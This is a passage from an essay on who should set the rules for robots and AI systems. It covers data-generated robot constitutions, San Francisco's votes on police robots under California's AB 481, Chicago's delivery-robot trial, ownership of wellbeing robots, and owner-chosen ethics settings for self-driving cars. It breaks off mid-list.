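Robots can cause physical harm as well as the harm chatbots do through words. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method for generating constitutions for robots, mostly from data and AI models. They used models to turn photographs of real places and hospital injury records into descriptions of dangerous situations, and then into rules. A further automatic step amended the rules to make them less crude. A model using the best of these constitutions scored 84.3 per cent on the team's own safety benchmark, higher than models with no constitution or one written by people.

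Basing rules on injury records is a sensible way to handle physical danger. The records cover thousands of accidents that no workshop would think of, and few communities would disagree about preventing them. A care home's residents may well be safer with these rules than with any they could write themselves.

But the records contain only harms that send someone to hospital. They leave out the resident whose daughter got a message about a missed pill, and the one who felt humiliated when a robot came in while she was undressed. The models that write the rules could guess at these harms from their training, but the residents know which ones they mind. The amending step works on a constitution roughly as Botender's provocations work on an instruction, except that no community member sees the awkward case and gives an opinion.

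### Who writes, how they decide and who can change it

| Route | Who contributes | How they reach a decision | Who can change the rules later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botender | A few active members of one server | Discussion, shared editing and votes, with examples of the bot's replies | Members with access, given enough upvotes |
| PolicyCraft | Students in one class | Discussion, shared editing and votes, with concrete cases | The instructors, who asked for comments |
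| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | Votes on statements | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's exercise | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Individual rankings with reasons, then company review | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's robot constitutions | No particular community | Models generate and amend rules from data | The developer |

A local group knows things a national sample can't. The research laboratory's bot, for example, tells newcomers the lab's room number, how to apply for access and where to find free coffee. A national sample is better placed to set limits that should apply everywhere, partly because a small group can write rules that disadvantage members who weren't there.

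A company's rules and a community's rules can work together. OpenAI's Model Spec separates a small number of hard rules from a larger set of defaults, which the businesses and people using a model can override. A care home could write its own instructions within the hard rules, as the Discord groups in effect did when they built their bots on GPT-4.1. Its residents could decide that the robot should always knock, or that it should never discuss medicines with relatives. They could not remove a hard rule, and if they thought one was wrong, they could only complain to the company.

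It is less clear whether discussion produces better rules than votes alone. Students in both groups of the PolicyCraft trial could discuss the rules, so the trial shows the value of concrete cases, not of discussion. Huang and colleagues thought that deliberation might have produced more considered principles, but they didn't test this. OpenAI's participants gave reasons, but only the company could weigh those reasons against each other. In a care home, a private vote would also protect residents who don't want to contradict the staff they depend on.

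Test cases seem worth having with either method, and they are also useful after the rules take effect. A norm stored as a number stays the same until someone edits it, but the effect of a written rule depends on the model that interprets it. If a supplier replaced the model in a care-home robot, the robot might start waiting five seconds instead of thirty after knocking, even though the rule still said "knock and wait". Residents who had saved their test cases could rerun them to see what had changed. If they had only voted on the wording, they would not notice until the robot came into their rooms sooner than before.

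Suspending a rule should also be easier than adding one. In Botender, removing a task takes as many upvotes as adding one. That does little harm when the worst outcome is an irritating bot, but a resident frightened by a robot should be able to suspend the rule immediately, without anyone else's approval. The group can then vote on whether to restore it.

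## Public decisions on whether a robot may be used

A group that writes rules for a robot has usually accepted that the robot will be used. The people it affects may first want to decide whether it should be used at all, and in some places an elected body can decide this for them. In California, for example, state law lets a city council refuse police robots.

### California's law on police equipment

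The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021), or AB 481, is based on the principle that the public has a right to take part in decisions about "military equipment" for the police. Its broad definition of the term includes armoured vehicles, tear gas and assault rifles. The first item on the list is "unmanned, remotely piloted, powered aerial or ground vehicles", which includes drones and bomb-disposal robots.

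Before they acquire such equipment, seek money for it or use it in a new way, the police must write a policy that sets out its purpose, cost, permitted uses and training. They have to publish the policy at least 30 days before a public hearing. The body that oversees them, usually a city council or county board, then hears comments from the public and votes. It may approve the policy only if it finds that:

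- no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe
- the policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety and civil rights
- any purchase is cost-effective compared with the alternatives
- the police followed any earlier policy, or have put right their failures to do so

Every year the police must report on how they used the equipment and hold a public meeting about the report, and the council must vote on whether to renew its approval.

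AB 481 also applied to equipment the police already had. If a council did not approve a proposed policy within 180 days of receiving it, the police had to stop using the equipment until the council approved one. When nobody makes a decision about a robot, it normally goes into use as its makers designed it, but under this law it stays out of use.

### San Francisco's reversal

In 2022 the San Francisco police had 17 remote-controlled robots, 12 of them working, which they used mainly to inspect and disarm bombs. Mission Local (2022) reported that the dispute over the robots began with the department's first draft policy, which did not mention force. Aaron Peskin chaired the committee reviewing the draft for the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council. He added a sentence that banned any use of robots as force against people.

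The police crossed this out and wrote that robots would "only be used as a deadly force option" if "risk of loss of life to members of the public or officers" was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD". Peskin accepted the change because the department had persuaded him that deadly force might sometimes be the only option. His committee approved it unanimously.

According to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022), a robot might carry an explosive charge into a building to disorient or incapacitate someone violent and armed. The police did not plan to give the robots guns. In 2016, Dallas police had used a robot to blow up a sharpshooter who had killed five officers, and San Francisco owned the same model. Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022)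 reports that an assistant chief also mentioned the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas as a case where a robot might help.

Opponents thought officers would find it easier to kill from a distance. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* points out that the city's police were already 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people between 2013 and 2021. It also argues that a robot would not have been a safe or effective response in Las Vegas. That may be right, but Dallas is a harder case for opponents because the robot there did end the attack.

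On 29 November, after more than two hours of debate, the supervisors tightened the policy's wording and approved it. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would fail, and only three senior officers could authorise a killing. But a city ordinance needs two votes, and the story became national news in the week between them. On 5 December, protesters gathered outside City Hall with the three supervisors who had voted no. The San Francisco Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) put the crowd at about a hundred.

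The voting figures come from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) and, for the last row, its *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026).

| Date | What the supervisors decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2022 | To approve the policy, including deadly force by robots as a last resort | 8–3 |
| 6 December 2022 | To replace that permission with a ban | 8–3 |
| 6 December 2022 | To approve the policy with the ban | 11–0 |
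| 13 December 2022 | To give the policy final approval | 10–1 |
| 30 June 2026 | To accept the police's report for 2025 and let them keep using the equipment | 11–0 |

Five supervisors changed sides, including Peskin and Gordon Mar. Mar said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force by Police* (2022). Some officials objected that nothing of substance had changed in a week, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). The main arguments were indeed available before the first vote, but many more people were watching by the second.

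The ban is still in force. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* includes the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The supervisors sent the wider question back to committee in 2022, so they could still lift the ban. According to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), officers used robots outside training seven times, with no injuries or complaints. All of these uses involved small robots that officers throw into a building to look for suspects. The department held two public meetings about the report in February 2026, and its presentation to the Police Commission records no public feedback at either.

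### What a power to refuse leaves out

The San Francisco supervisors' vote was binding, unlike the results of any of the design workshops. It applied to a police department that already owned robots and wanted the option to kill with them. The older people who designed a robot's visits to their rooms could ask that it knock, but nobody had to build that robot or keep an unwanted one away.

Eleven politicians had the power to decide, however, and residents could only try to persuade them. On Arnstein's ladder, a public comment at a hearing is consultation. The ACLU of Northern California concedes in its account that most elected officials in the state avoid limiting the police unless the public pushes them to.

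A yes-or-no vote also gives people little influence over the robot's behaviour. The police may still use robots for "criminal apprehensions" and when "executing a warrant". The policy has no rule on how a robot should announce itself to a family during a search, how close it may come to a child, or what it should do if the people inside don't speak English. A workshop with people whose homes the police had searched could have produced such rules.

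The final ban rules out only deadly force, whereas Peskin's original sentence ruled out any force. The police could therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover an explosive charge meant to disorient someone, which they classed in their 2022 statement as an "intermediate" option unless it caused serious injury or death. The supervisors might have closed this gap if they had tested the wording on specific cases, as the Discord groups did with their bots' instructions.

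Other councils have used the law unevenly. Oakland's police wanted to be able to arm robots with shotguns but gave up after public opposition. A campaigner who tracks the law told the Associated Press in Fortune (2022) that many of the policies other cities approved were vague about armed robots, and that some departments may assume they have permission. *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation Regarding Military Equipment* (2025), a memo to local governments from the ACLU of Northern California and American Friends Service Committee, reports that some councils approved everything without comment and some police agencies held no public meetings. About half of the state's 58 county sheriffs left some or all of their assault rifles out of their reports, which matters because a council can't refuse equipment it doesn't know about. Both organisations campaign against the militarisation of the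 police, but the omissions are easy to check.

### People who share the sidewalk

Few people will ever encounter a police robot, but many already meet delivery robots on the sidewalk. Most of these people are bystanders who have not ordered anything, so a company that tests its robot only with customers will learn little about them.

In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) studied people for whom meeting a robot in public can be a serious problem. They report that a delivery robot stopped on a curb cut, the small ramp between road and sidewalk, and blocked a wheelchair user's way. After she described this online, the company briefly took the robot off the streets. Some people accused her of "whining" because the robot hadn't hit her.

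The researchers first interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and showed them videos and pictures of robots. The robots differed in eight respects, including size, speed, whether they travelled alone or in threes, and whether they steered round a pedestrian or stopped. Participants felt they would have to compete with the robots for space. Many sidewalks are already too narrow, uneven or cluttered for a wheelchair, and a robot adds a moving obstacle.

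The researchers then interviewed eight roboticists, four from companies and four from universities. The roboticists said that robotics companies often deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. Both groups thought it should be part of the design from the start. Finally, four people with disabilities each spent 90 minutes designing an accessible public robot with a roboticist.

It was a good idea to pair people who know where a wheelchair gets stuck with roboticists who know what a robot can detect, because they could talk directly. But everyone met by video call, so nobody had to get past a real robot on a street. The roboticists also couldn't commit a company to anything.

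Better behaviour would solve part of the problem. Engineers could program a robot never to stop on a curb cut and to reverse when it meets a wheelchair, but they can't widen a narrow sidewalk, and ten robots would still obstruct it even if each one gave way. On 31 August 2026, several delivery robots blocked a sidewalk in Chicago as they left their station. The company said an error had made them all change route at once, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The number of robots on a street is up to whoever issues the permits.

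### Chicago's delivery robots

Chicago's city council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* presented the trial as a way to help businesses and to learn how robots fit in with pedestrians. Coco started in two wards in late 2024. Serve Robotics brought 50 robots to the North and West Sides in September 2025, and the two companies eventually had about 100 between them, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

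A resident started a petition to pause the trial. By 8 December 2025 it had collected more than 2,350 signatures and over 350 incident reports, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). The city added a robot category to its complaints line, and several council members asked residents of their wards for their views.

In the 1st Ward, both companies wanted to expand. The ward's council member, Daniel La Spata, held a meeting where residents questioned the companies about accessibility, data and safety, and then ran an online survey. Almost 500 people replied, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*, and the Chicago Sun-Times (2026) reported that 83.7 per cent strongly disagreed with the expansion. La Spata announced that the expansion would not go ahead. Coco continued to operate in the part of the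 ward it already served.

The residents got what most respondents had asked for, but they had no formal power over the decision, and La Spata could have ignored the survey. The survey asked about expansion, so residents could not use it to set conditions, such as a lower speed or a ban on stopping at curb cuts. It covered one of 50 wards.

Elsewhere in the city, robots crashed into two bus shelters within seven days, and La Spata asked what residents gained from the robots, Government Technology reported. In October 2026, two lawsuits accused the companies of illegally collecting biometric information, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy* (2026). Here too, the robots would have to leave the streets if the council did nothing, because the trial cannot continue past May 2027 without a vote to extend it.

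### Who owns the robot?

The lawsuits in Chicago are about what companies do with a robot's data, which a passer-by can't tell from watching it. Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Who Owns the Robot?*, found similar concerns about robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. They held workshops at the University of Cambridge with three groups, 22 people in all:

- six visitors to a science festival, who each did a short positive-psychology exercise with a robot and then gave an interview of about ten minutes
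- twelve people at a conference for women in computer science, who watched a video of such an exercise and discussed it for about 40 minutes
- four academics with an interest in the history and philosophy of science, who also watched the video and discussed it

Everyone filled in the ethics sheet from the co-design canvases that Axelsson helped create. The sheet covers physical safety, data security, transparency, equality, emotions and how the robot might enforce behaviour. To let people speak freely, the researchers did not record the discussions and worked instead from the sheets and their own notes. They grouped the results under four questions.

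*Is it safe, and how can we know that?* Participants worried less about injuries than about emotional harm, such as a child becoming too attached to a robot. They wanted robots to be tested with a wide range of people.

Some participants raised concerns about who the robot is built for and with. One feared a robot that could "only talk about yoga and green juice", and added that its price would affect whom it helped. Others asked why robots are always white.

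The academics said they would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer could see the data. They imagined having to "perform a type of wellness" so that the company could win an award for looking after its staff. They thought a robot from a healthcare provider might be different.

In a study by Axelsson and colleagues, one participant worried that once a robot existed, people would assume they should use it. The researchers conclude that anyone who doesn't want a robot should be able to decline it without losing access to help.

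The three groups are a narrow sample. Most of the people who gave details about themselves had degrees, and nobody had lived with a wellbeing robot. Axelsson and colleagues call the groups communities only in the loose sense that their members share interests. The questions are still useful, especially the one about ownership, because changing the robot's behaviour cannot settle it.

An employee could reasonably accept a robot from a hospital and refuse an identical one from their employer. Both robots might speak gently, ask before they store anything and delete a conversation on request. But the employer decides who is promoted and who is dismissed, and could make the sessions compulsory or install an update that removes the delete button. Engineers can limit the employer's power to some extent, for example by encrypting the conversations with a key that only the employee holds, but only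 a contract, a law or a different owner could stop a manager from asking why someone has skipped three sessions.

An employee who has a real choice can turn down a robot on her own, but a pedestrian can't, because a delivery robot will be on the sidewalk whether she agrees or not. Bystanders have to act collectively to have any power to refuse.

### The case against local vetoes

One objection to refusing a robot is that it also means losing what the robot does. In Chicago, a speaker quoted in the Chicago Sun-Times pointed out that a meal that doesn't come by robot will come by "a car or a truck or something else". Cars cause congestion and kill people. Some residents with disabilities may also want cheap deliveries because they find it hard to get to the shops.

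A refusal can be partial. San Francisco banned the use of robots to kill but kept its bomb-disposal robots, and the 1st Ward stopped the expansion but kept the existing service. The objection about cars depends on how many robot deliveries replace car journeys rather than walks to the restaurant. A city running a trial could measure this and publish the result before its council votes.

A more serious worry is that a vocal few will decide for everyone. A Chicago ward has about 55,000 residents, so fewer than one in a hundred answered La Spata's survey, and people with a grievance were probably the most likely to reply. The protest in San Francisco drew about a hundred people in a city of more than 800,000. San Francisco's voters later passed a measure that lets the police use much new technology without the supervisors' approval, according to 48 Hills (2024), which is some evidence that the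 wider public disagreed with the protesters about police technology in general. State law still requires the annual review of military equipment, but Dean Preston, a supervisor who had opposed the robots from the start, said the 2023 review never took place.

The worry is justified where officials treat a survey like La Spata's as a measure of public opinion. A random sample of residents would be a better guide. But the 350 incident reports in Chicago can be useful without being representative, because whether a robot blocked a ramp doesn't depend on how many neighbours like robots. In San Francisco, elected supervisors, not the protesters, made the decision. They did so in public, and voters could remove them for it.

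The few who complain may also be the people with the most to lose. Wheelchair users are a small minority, and most of their neighbours could easily get past a delivery robot, so a ward-wide vote might approve robots that prevent some residents from using their own streets. Local votes therefore can't be the only protection. US regulations already require sidewalks to be accessible to everyone, and a council should not be able to waive that requirement because robots are popular.

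If a gunman attacked San Francisco and a robot could have stopped him, the supervisors' ban would be partly responsible for the deaths that followed. The supervisors had to weigh that rare case against the risk that officers would use the power wrongly or too readily. AB 481 requires them to vote on the equipment again every year, so they can revisit the ban, but a later change of policy would not help anyone already killed by a gunman or, by mistake, by a robot.

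## Letting each owner choose a self-driving car's ethics

Some philosophers and lawyers have proposed letting each owner or passenger of a self-driving car decide how it weighs the people inside against the people outside when a crash is unavoidable. Unlike a council's decision about robots, which binds everyone in the city, including people who disagree with it, this would give each user complete control over one part of the car's specification. A stranger could die because of that user's choice.

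### The tunnel problem

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, describes a man called Steve whose self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out and trips in front of the entrance. The car can't brake in time, so it will either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar argues in four steps that Steve should choose which:

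1. The choice is a moral one with no objective answer, so engineers can't find the answer by testing.
2. The car is a "moral proxy", meaning that it acts on behalf of whoever set it. If Google's engineers program it always to protect Steve, it acts for Google.
3. Steve's life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not, so he is the right person to decide.
4. A manufacturer that decides for him is therefore paternalistic, even if it happens to pick what he would have picked.

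Millar therefore argues that designers should build the options into the car, explain what they mean morally, and ask the user to choose. The model comes from medicine, where a patient near the end of her life may decide whether her implanted defibrillator stays switched on.

The argument for letting owners choose is persuasive when applied to some owners. Steve, for example, might believe he has a duty to risk his own life for a child. If only one of them could be saved, a car that always protected him would kill the child on his behalf and against his convictions.

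But the third step leaves out the child, whose life is equally at risk. Switching off a defibrillator affects the patient's own survival, whereas Steve's setting may kill someone else. The argument gives a good reason why Google should not decide alone, but the same reason counts against Steve deciding alone. Millar does accept some limits on the owner's choice. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he thinks it would be absurd to let someone choose a program that swerves only to avoid males.

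Supporters of the proposal have also appealed to public opinion. The Open Roboethics initiative ran a poll on who should decide in the tunnel case. Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* cites a poll as a sign that designers who take this authority for themselves risk making less ethical technology. Even if a poll shows that people would trust Steve with the choice, that doesn't give him a right over the child's life.

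### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe a possible control that, in its simplest form, has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, every life counts equally and the car minimises the number of deaths. When the passengers are safe either way, for example if the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

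The outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. For each manoeuvre, the software multiplies the weight of the life at risk by the probability of death, then chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result.

| Weight on passenger / pedestrian | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Pedestrian's risk if it goes straight | Weighted risks | What the car does |
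|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 against 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 against 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 against 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 against 0.05 | Goes straight |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a one-in-ten risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal and think each legal system would have to set a limit on selfishness.

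### A prisoner's dilemma between owners

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object that personal settings would make everyone less safe, including the people who chose them. They favour a mandatory setting that minimises harm. In their example, summarised in *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), three people occupy two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. If a crash must kill everyone in one of the cars, a rule that minimises harm sacrifices the person travelling alone. If both cars are set to save their own occupants, the outcome depends on which car is in a position to decide, and an average of 1.5 people die. Each person's chance of dying rises from a third to a half.

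People would still choose the selfish setting, because the choice is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

Suppose Ana and Ben each own a self-driving car, and one day one of them is riding in their car when the other crosses the road in front of it. Each is equally likely to be the passenger. The car can swerve, which gives its passenger a 20 per cent chance of dying, or go straight, which gives the pedestrian a 60 per cent chance. An impartial car swerves and a selfish one goes straight. These numbers are invented, and the table uses them to show each owner's chance of dying in such an incident.

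| | Ben's car is impartial | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car is impartial** | Ana 10%, Ben 10% | Ana 40%, Ben 0% |
| **Ana's car is selfish** | Ana 0%, Ben 40% | Ana 30%, Ben 30% |

If both cars are impartial, Ana faces a 20 per cent risk half the time and no risk the other half, an average of 10 per cent. She can cut this to zero by switching her car to selfish. If Ben's car is already selfish, switching lowers her risk from 40 to 30 per cent. So she switches in either case. Ben reasons the same way, and both end up with three times the risk they would face under a mandatory impartial setting.

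The result assumes, among other things, that the owners regularly change places. If Ana were the passenger in more than three-quarters of these incidents, she would be safer if all cars were selfish than if all were impartial, and a mandatory setting would not be in her interest. Someone who only walks has the most to gain from impartial cars but has no setting to choose.

Another assumption is that owners care mostly about themselves. Switching lowers Ana's risk by 10 percentage points and raises Ben's by 30. If a stranger's death matters to her more than a third as much as her own, she will keep her car on the impartial setting whatever Ben does.

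The impartial setting must also lower the total risk. It does here, because swerving is less dangerous than going straight. If both manoeuvres carried the same risk, the settings would only determine who bore it. The last condition is that nothing else rewards or punishes the choice. Contissa and colleagues, however, expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, and a high enough premium could make Ana keep the impartial one.

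These assumptions are plausible for many drivers, so the argument is a good reason to restrict selfish settings, but a weaker reason to require everyone to use the same setting. An owner who chooses the altruistic setting makes other people safer, so that choice doesn't create the dilemma a mandatory rule is meant to solve.

### What people want for themselves and for others

Gogoll and Müller's argument is about what self-interested owners would do. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) used six online surveys of 1,928 Americans to study what people say they would do. *Science* published the paper in 2016.

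| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should it sacrifice its passenger to save a single pedestrian? | 23% approved; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, imagining a relative in it with you? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a protective car, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
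| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car? | Median of 59 out of 100 without such a law, 21 with it |

Participants approved of impartial cars and were comfortable with other people having them, but were less willing to buy one themselves. This is roughly the pattern that a prisoner's dilemma requires. Making the impartial setting mandatory is also a problem, because participants disliked the idea of a law requiring it and said such a law would put them off buying the car.

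Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a rule meant to save lives could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. As a hypothetical example, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in a region, self-driving cars that favor their passengers would kill 100, and impartial ones would kill 95. If requiring impartial cars delayed the switch from human drivers by one year, 900 more people would die that year than with cars that favor their passengers. The impartial cars would then save five more lives a year, so it would take 180 years to make up the loss.

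It is much less certain how long a rule would actually delay the switch. Participants earned 25 cents each for judging crashes in which someone was sure to die, and few people have just been thinking about such a crash when they buy a car. Bonnefon and colleagues say the large gap in the sixth survey reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new issue and may not last.

A later survey in Britain and Japan, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found a similar reluctance. Most Japanese respondents wanted cars to put pedestrians first, while the British were divided. Every mandatory setting attracted fewer potential buyers than a driverless car with no setting specified. The paper suggests that personal settings could therefore lead more people to use the cars and so save more lives. But a car with no setting specified is different from one whose buyer must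 decide whom it would kill, and having to decide might put some buyers off.

Owners may also matter less than these surveys imply. A driverless taxi belongs to a company, so the owner has no life at risk in a crash. Millar's argument would then require letting each passenger choose the setting, possibly during the ride.

### People who had no say

Pedestrians have no part in setting a car's ethical knob, no matter who sets it. On Arnstein's ladder, the car's owner has something like full control, while a person crossing the road in front of it is below even the rung of informing, because nothing on the outside of the car shows the setting.

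Defenders of the knob can reply that pedestrians are already in this position, because a human driver may save herself at a pedestrian's expense without the pedestrian's consent. Contissa and colleagues point out that the law may excuse her, because she faces a danger she did not create and has no other way to escape it.

Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, draws a useful distinction between reacting in a crash and choosing a setting beforehand. Drivers react within a fraction of a second, and people have had to accept the outcome as fate. Someone chooses a setting deliberately, in advance, and it can apply to every crash the car is ever in. The law can excuse a frightened driver after a crash without letting her plan the same result ahead of time. Kirchmair concludes that neither manufacturers nor owners should decide these cases, because the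 state has a duty to protect everyone's life.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or mandatory. Nobody would then have to decide in advance, but a car without a setting still does something when a child falls in front of it. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it puts the child at risk rather than the passenger. Leaving out the setting would be the manufacturer's choice, as with the care-home robot that had no rule for missed pills.

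### Responsibility moves from the maker to the owner

The knob would also change who is legally responsible for a death, which Contissa and colleagues see as one of its advantages. A programmer who decides in advance that a car should kill several pedestrians to save one passenger is in no danger, so the defence of necessity probably would not apply. It might apply to a passenger who makes the same choice, because the passenger's own life is at stake, though the passenger could still have to pay compensation. The manufacturer would in principle have no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car, unless its knob allowed illegal settings. Contissa and colleagues think this could make it easier to bring self-driving cars to market.

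This is convenient for manufacturers, and it gives them a reason to offer choices that owners may not want. It also puts too much of the responsibility on the owner. In the table of knob settings, if the passenger has chosen a weight of 0.6, the car kills the pedestrian when the software estimates the pedestrian's risk at 70 per cent, but not when it estimates 90 per cent. The manufacturer chose the sensors, the training data and the method that produced that estimate. If the software estimated 70 per cent when the true risk was 90, the pedestrian died because of the manufacturer's error, and the owner's setting should not excuse it.

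A fair division of blame would hold owners responsible for choosing an unusually selfish setting, if the law allowed one, and manufacturers responsible for how the car carried it out. Investigators could divide blame this way only if the car recorded the setting and the estimates it used. The owner's share should also depend on whether they could have known what the setting would do.

### Owners cannot foresee what a setting does

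Millar wants owners to give informed consent, as patients do, but a patient usually consents to one treatment whose main risks a doctor can describe. A knob setting covers every crash the car might have, and its effects depend on probabilities that the owner never sees. Few people who set the knob to 0.6, slightly favoring themselves, would guess that this choice could decide whether someone lived.

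Even "impartial" is ambiguous, and Contissa and colleagues compare two versions of it. Suppose going straight would give one pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving would give each of three passers-by a 60 per cent chance.

- A utilitarian car adds up the risks. It expects 0.9 deaths if it goes straight and 1.8 if it swerves, so it goes straight.
- A car based on Rawls's concern for the worst-off, as Derek Leben has proposed, looks at the person in the greatest danger. That person faces a 90 per cent risk if the car goes straight and 60 per cent if it swerves, so it swerves.

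Both cars treat everyone equally but do opposite things, so an owner who picked "impartial" from a menu would not know which version they were getting. Contissa and colleagues prefer the utilitarian version. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would have a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car went straight and a 45 per cent chance if it swerved.

Manufacturers could show owners concrete cases before they choose their car's ethics, much as Botender shows people a bot's replies before they vote. This would help with the ambiguity, but pedestrians would still bear the consequences of the owner's choice, however well the owner understands them.

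### What German guidance and current rules allow

Germany considered these questions earlier than most countries. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by its transport minister published rules for automated driving, which Kirchmair analyses. The commission put human life above animals and property and prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It held that genuine dilemmas between one life and another depend on the actual situation, so nobody can program an answer that is ethically beyond question. It said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It also refused to require anyone to sacrifice themselves for others. Its members could not agree on a consistent explanation for some of these positions.

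Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of the guidance into law. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh people by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree added that when a car can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside, it must not treat those people's lives as less important. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

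The European Union has almost the same two rules in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which opened the way to automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, left them unchanged. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems. It requires these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The requirements UN News describes cover crash prevention, testing and data recording, not how to divide harm that a car can't prevent.

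The German and EU rules would therefore exclude the egoistic half of the knob. They leave more room for the altruistic half, because they prohibit a car from ranking outsiders below its occupants but don't prohibit the reverse. Kirchmair criticises the German law for not specifying whether a car should swerve into one person to avoid killing five. The passenger's preference about their own life is irrelevant in that case.

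### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

These rules are sensibly one-sided. Millar is right that a manufacturer shouldn't overrule Steve if he would rather die than kill a child, because that decision is about his own life. Choosing to have the car kill the child would be a decision about her life. A user may reasonably give up some of their own protection, but should not be able to lower anyone else's below a level that applies to every car. Setting that level is a public decision, so pedestrians should have as much say in it as owners.

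A continuous ethics knob could let passengers give their own lives any weight from 0 (fully altruistic) to 0.5 (impartial). But the choice has to belong to the person at risk, not to whoever bought the car. If a father chooses the altruistic setting while his daughter is in the back seat, the car would sacrifice her too, and he has no right to make that choice for her. The car would have to return to the impartial setting unless everyone in it was an adult who had agreed to a different one.

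The same distinction can help with machines that don't make life-or-death decisions. Suppose a home robot has a camera and a microphone, and its owner can choose what it saves. If she lets it keep a record of her days so it can remind her where she left her glasses, she risks mainly her own privacy, so she should be free to do it even if the manufacturer thinks it unwise.

A setting that records the owner's visitors is different, though it may be on the same menu, because a friend who talks about a divorce in the owner's kitchen has not agreed to let the robot store the conversation. This setting may also create a prisoner's dilemma, since each household gains a little security by recording its guests, but everyone loses privacy in the other houses they visit. If people value that privacy more than the security, they would all be better off with robots that didn't record guests, but no single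 household could bring this about by changing its own setting.

Unlike a car, a home robot has time to ask people for consent. It could stop recording when a visitor arrives and start again only if the visitor agrees. That would work for a friend, who can refuse and still stay, but less well for a cleaner, who may agree for fear of losing her job. The safer rule is that the robot doesn't record people who work in the home unless they, or an organisation that represents them, have negotiated the terms.

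The distinction is hardest to apply when the owner needs to record someone else to protect herself. Suppose she depends on a daily carer and suspects him of stealing from her or hitting her. Like Steve, her own safety is at stake, and a robot that asked the carer's permission to record would not help her. But if any owner could record secretly by claiming to be afraid, visitors would have no protection. A law could allow secret recording on specific grounds, limit who may watch the footage, and require its deletion if it shows nothing wrong. Care workers and the people they look after should both help to write that law. The owner could then decide whether to use secret recording, but not which reasons justify it.

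## When taking part gives people real influence

Care workers could help to write a law on secret recording and still have no effect on it, for example if ministers had settled the text before inviting them. People who help to design a robot can end up in the same position. Yet supporters of participation often claim that it makes a design legitimate, meaning that the people affected have a reason to accept it even if they would have preferred something else. That claim needs four premises:

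1. The people the robot affects are present, either in person or through someone who can speak for them.
2. They understand the choices.
3. The process neither harms them nor steers them towards a particular answer.
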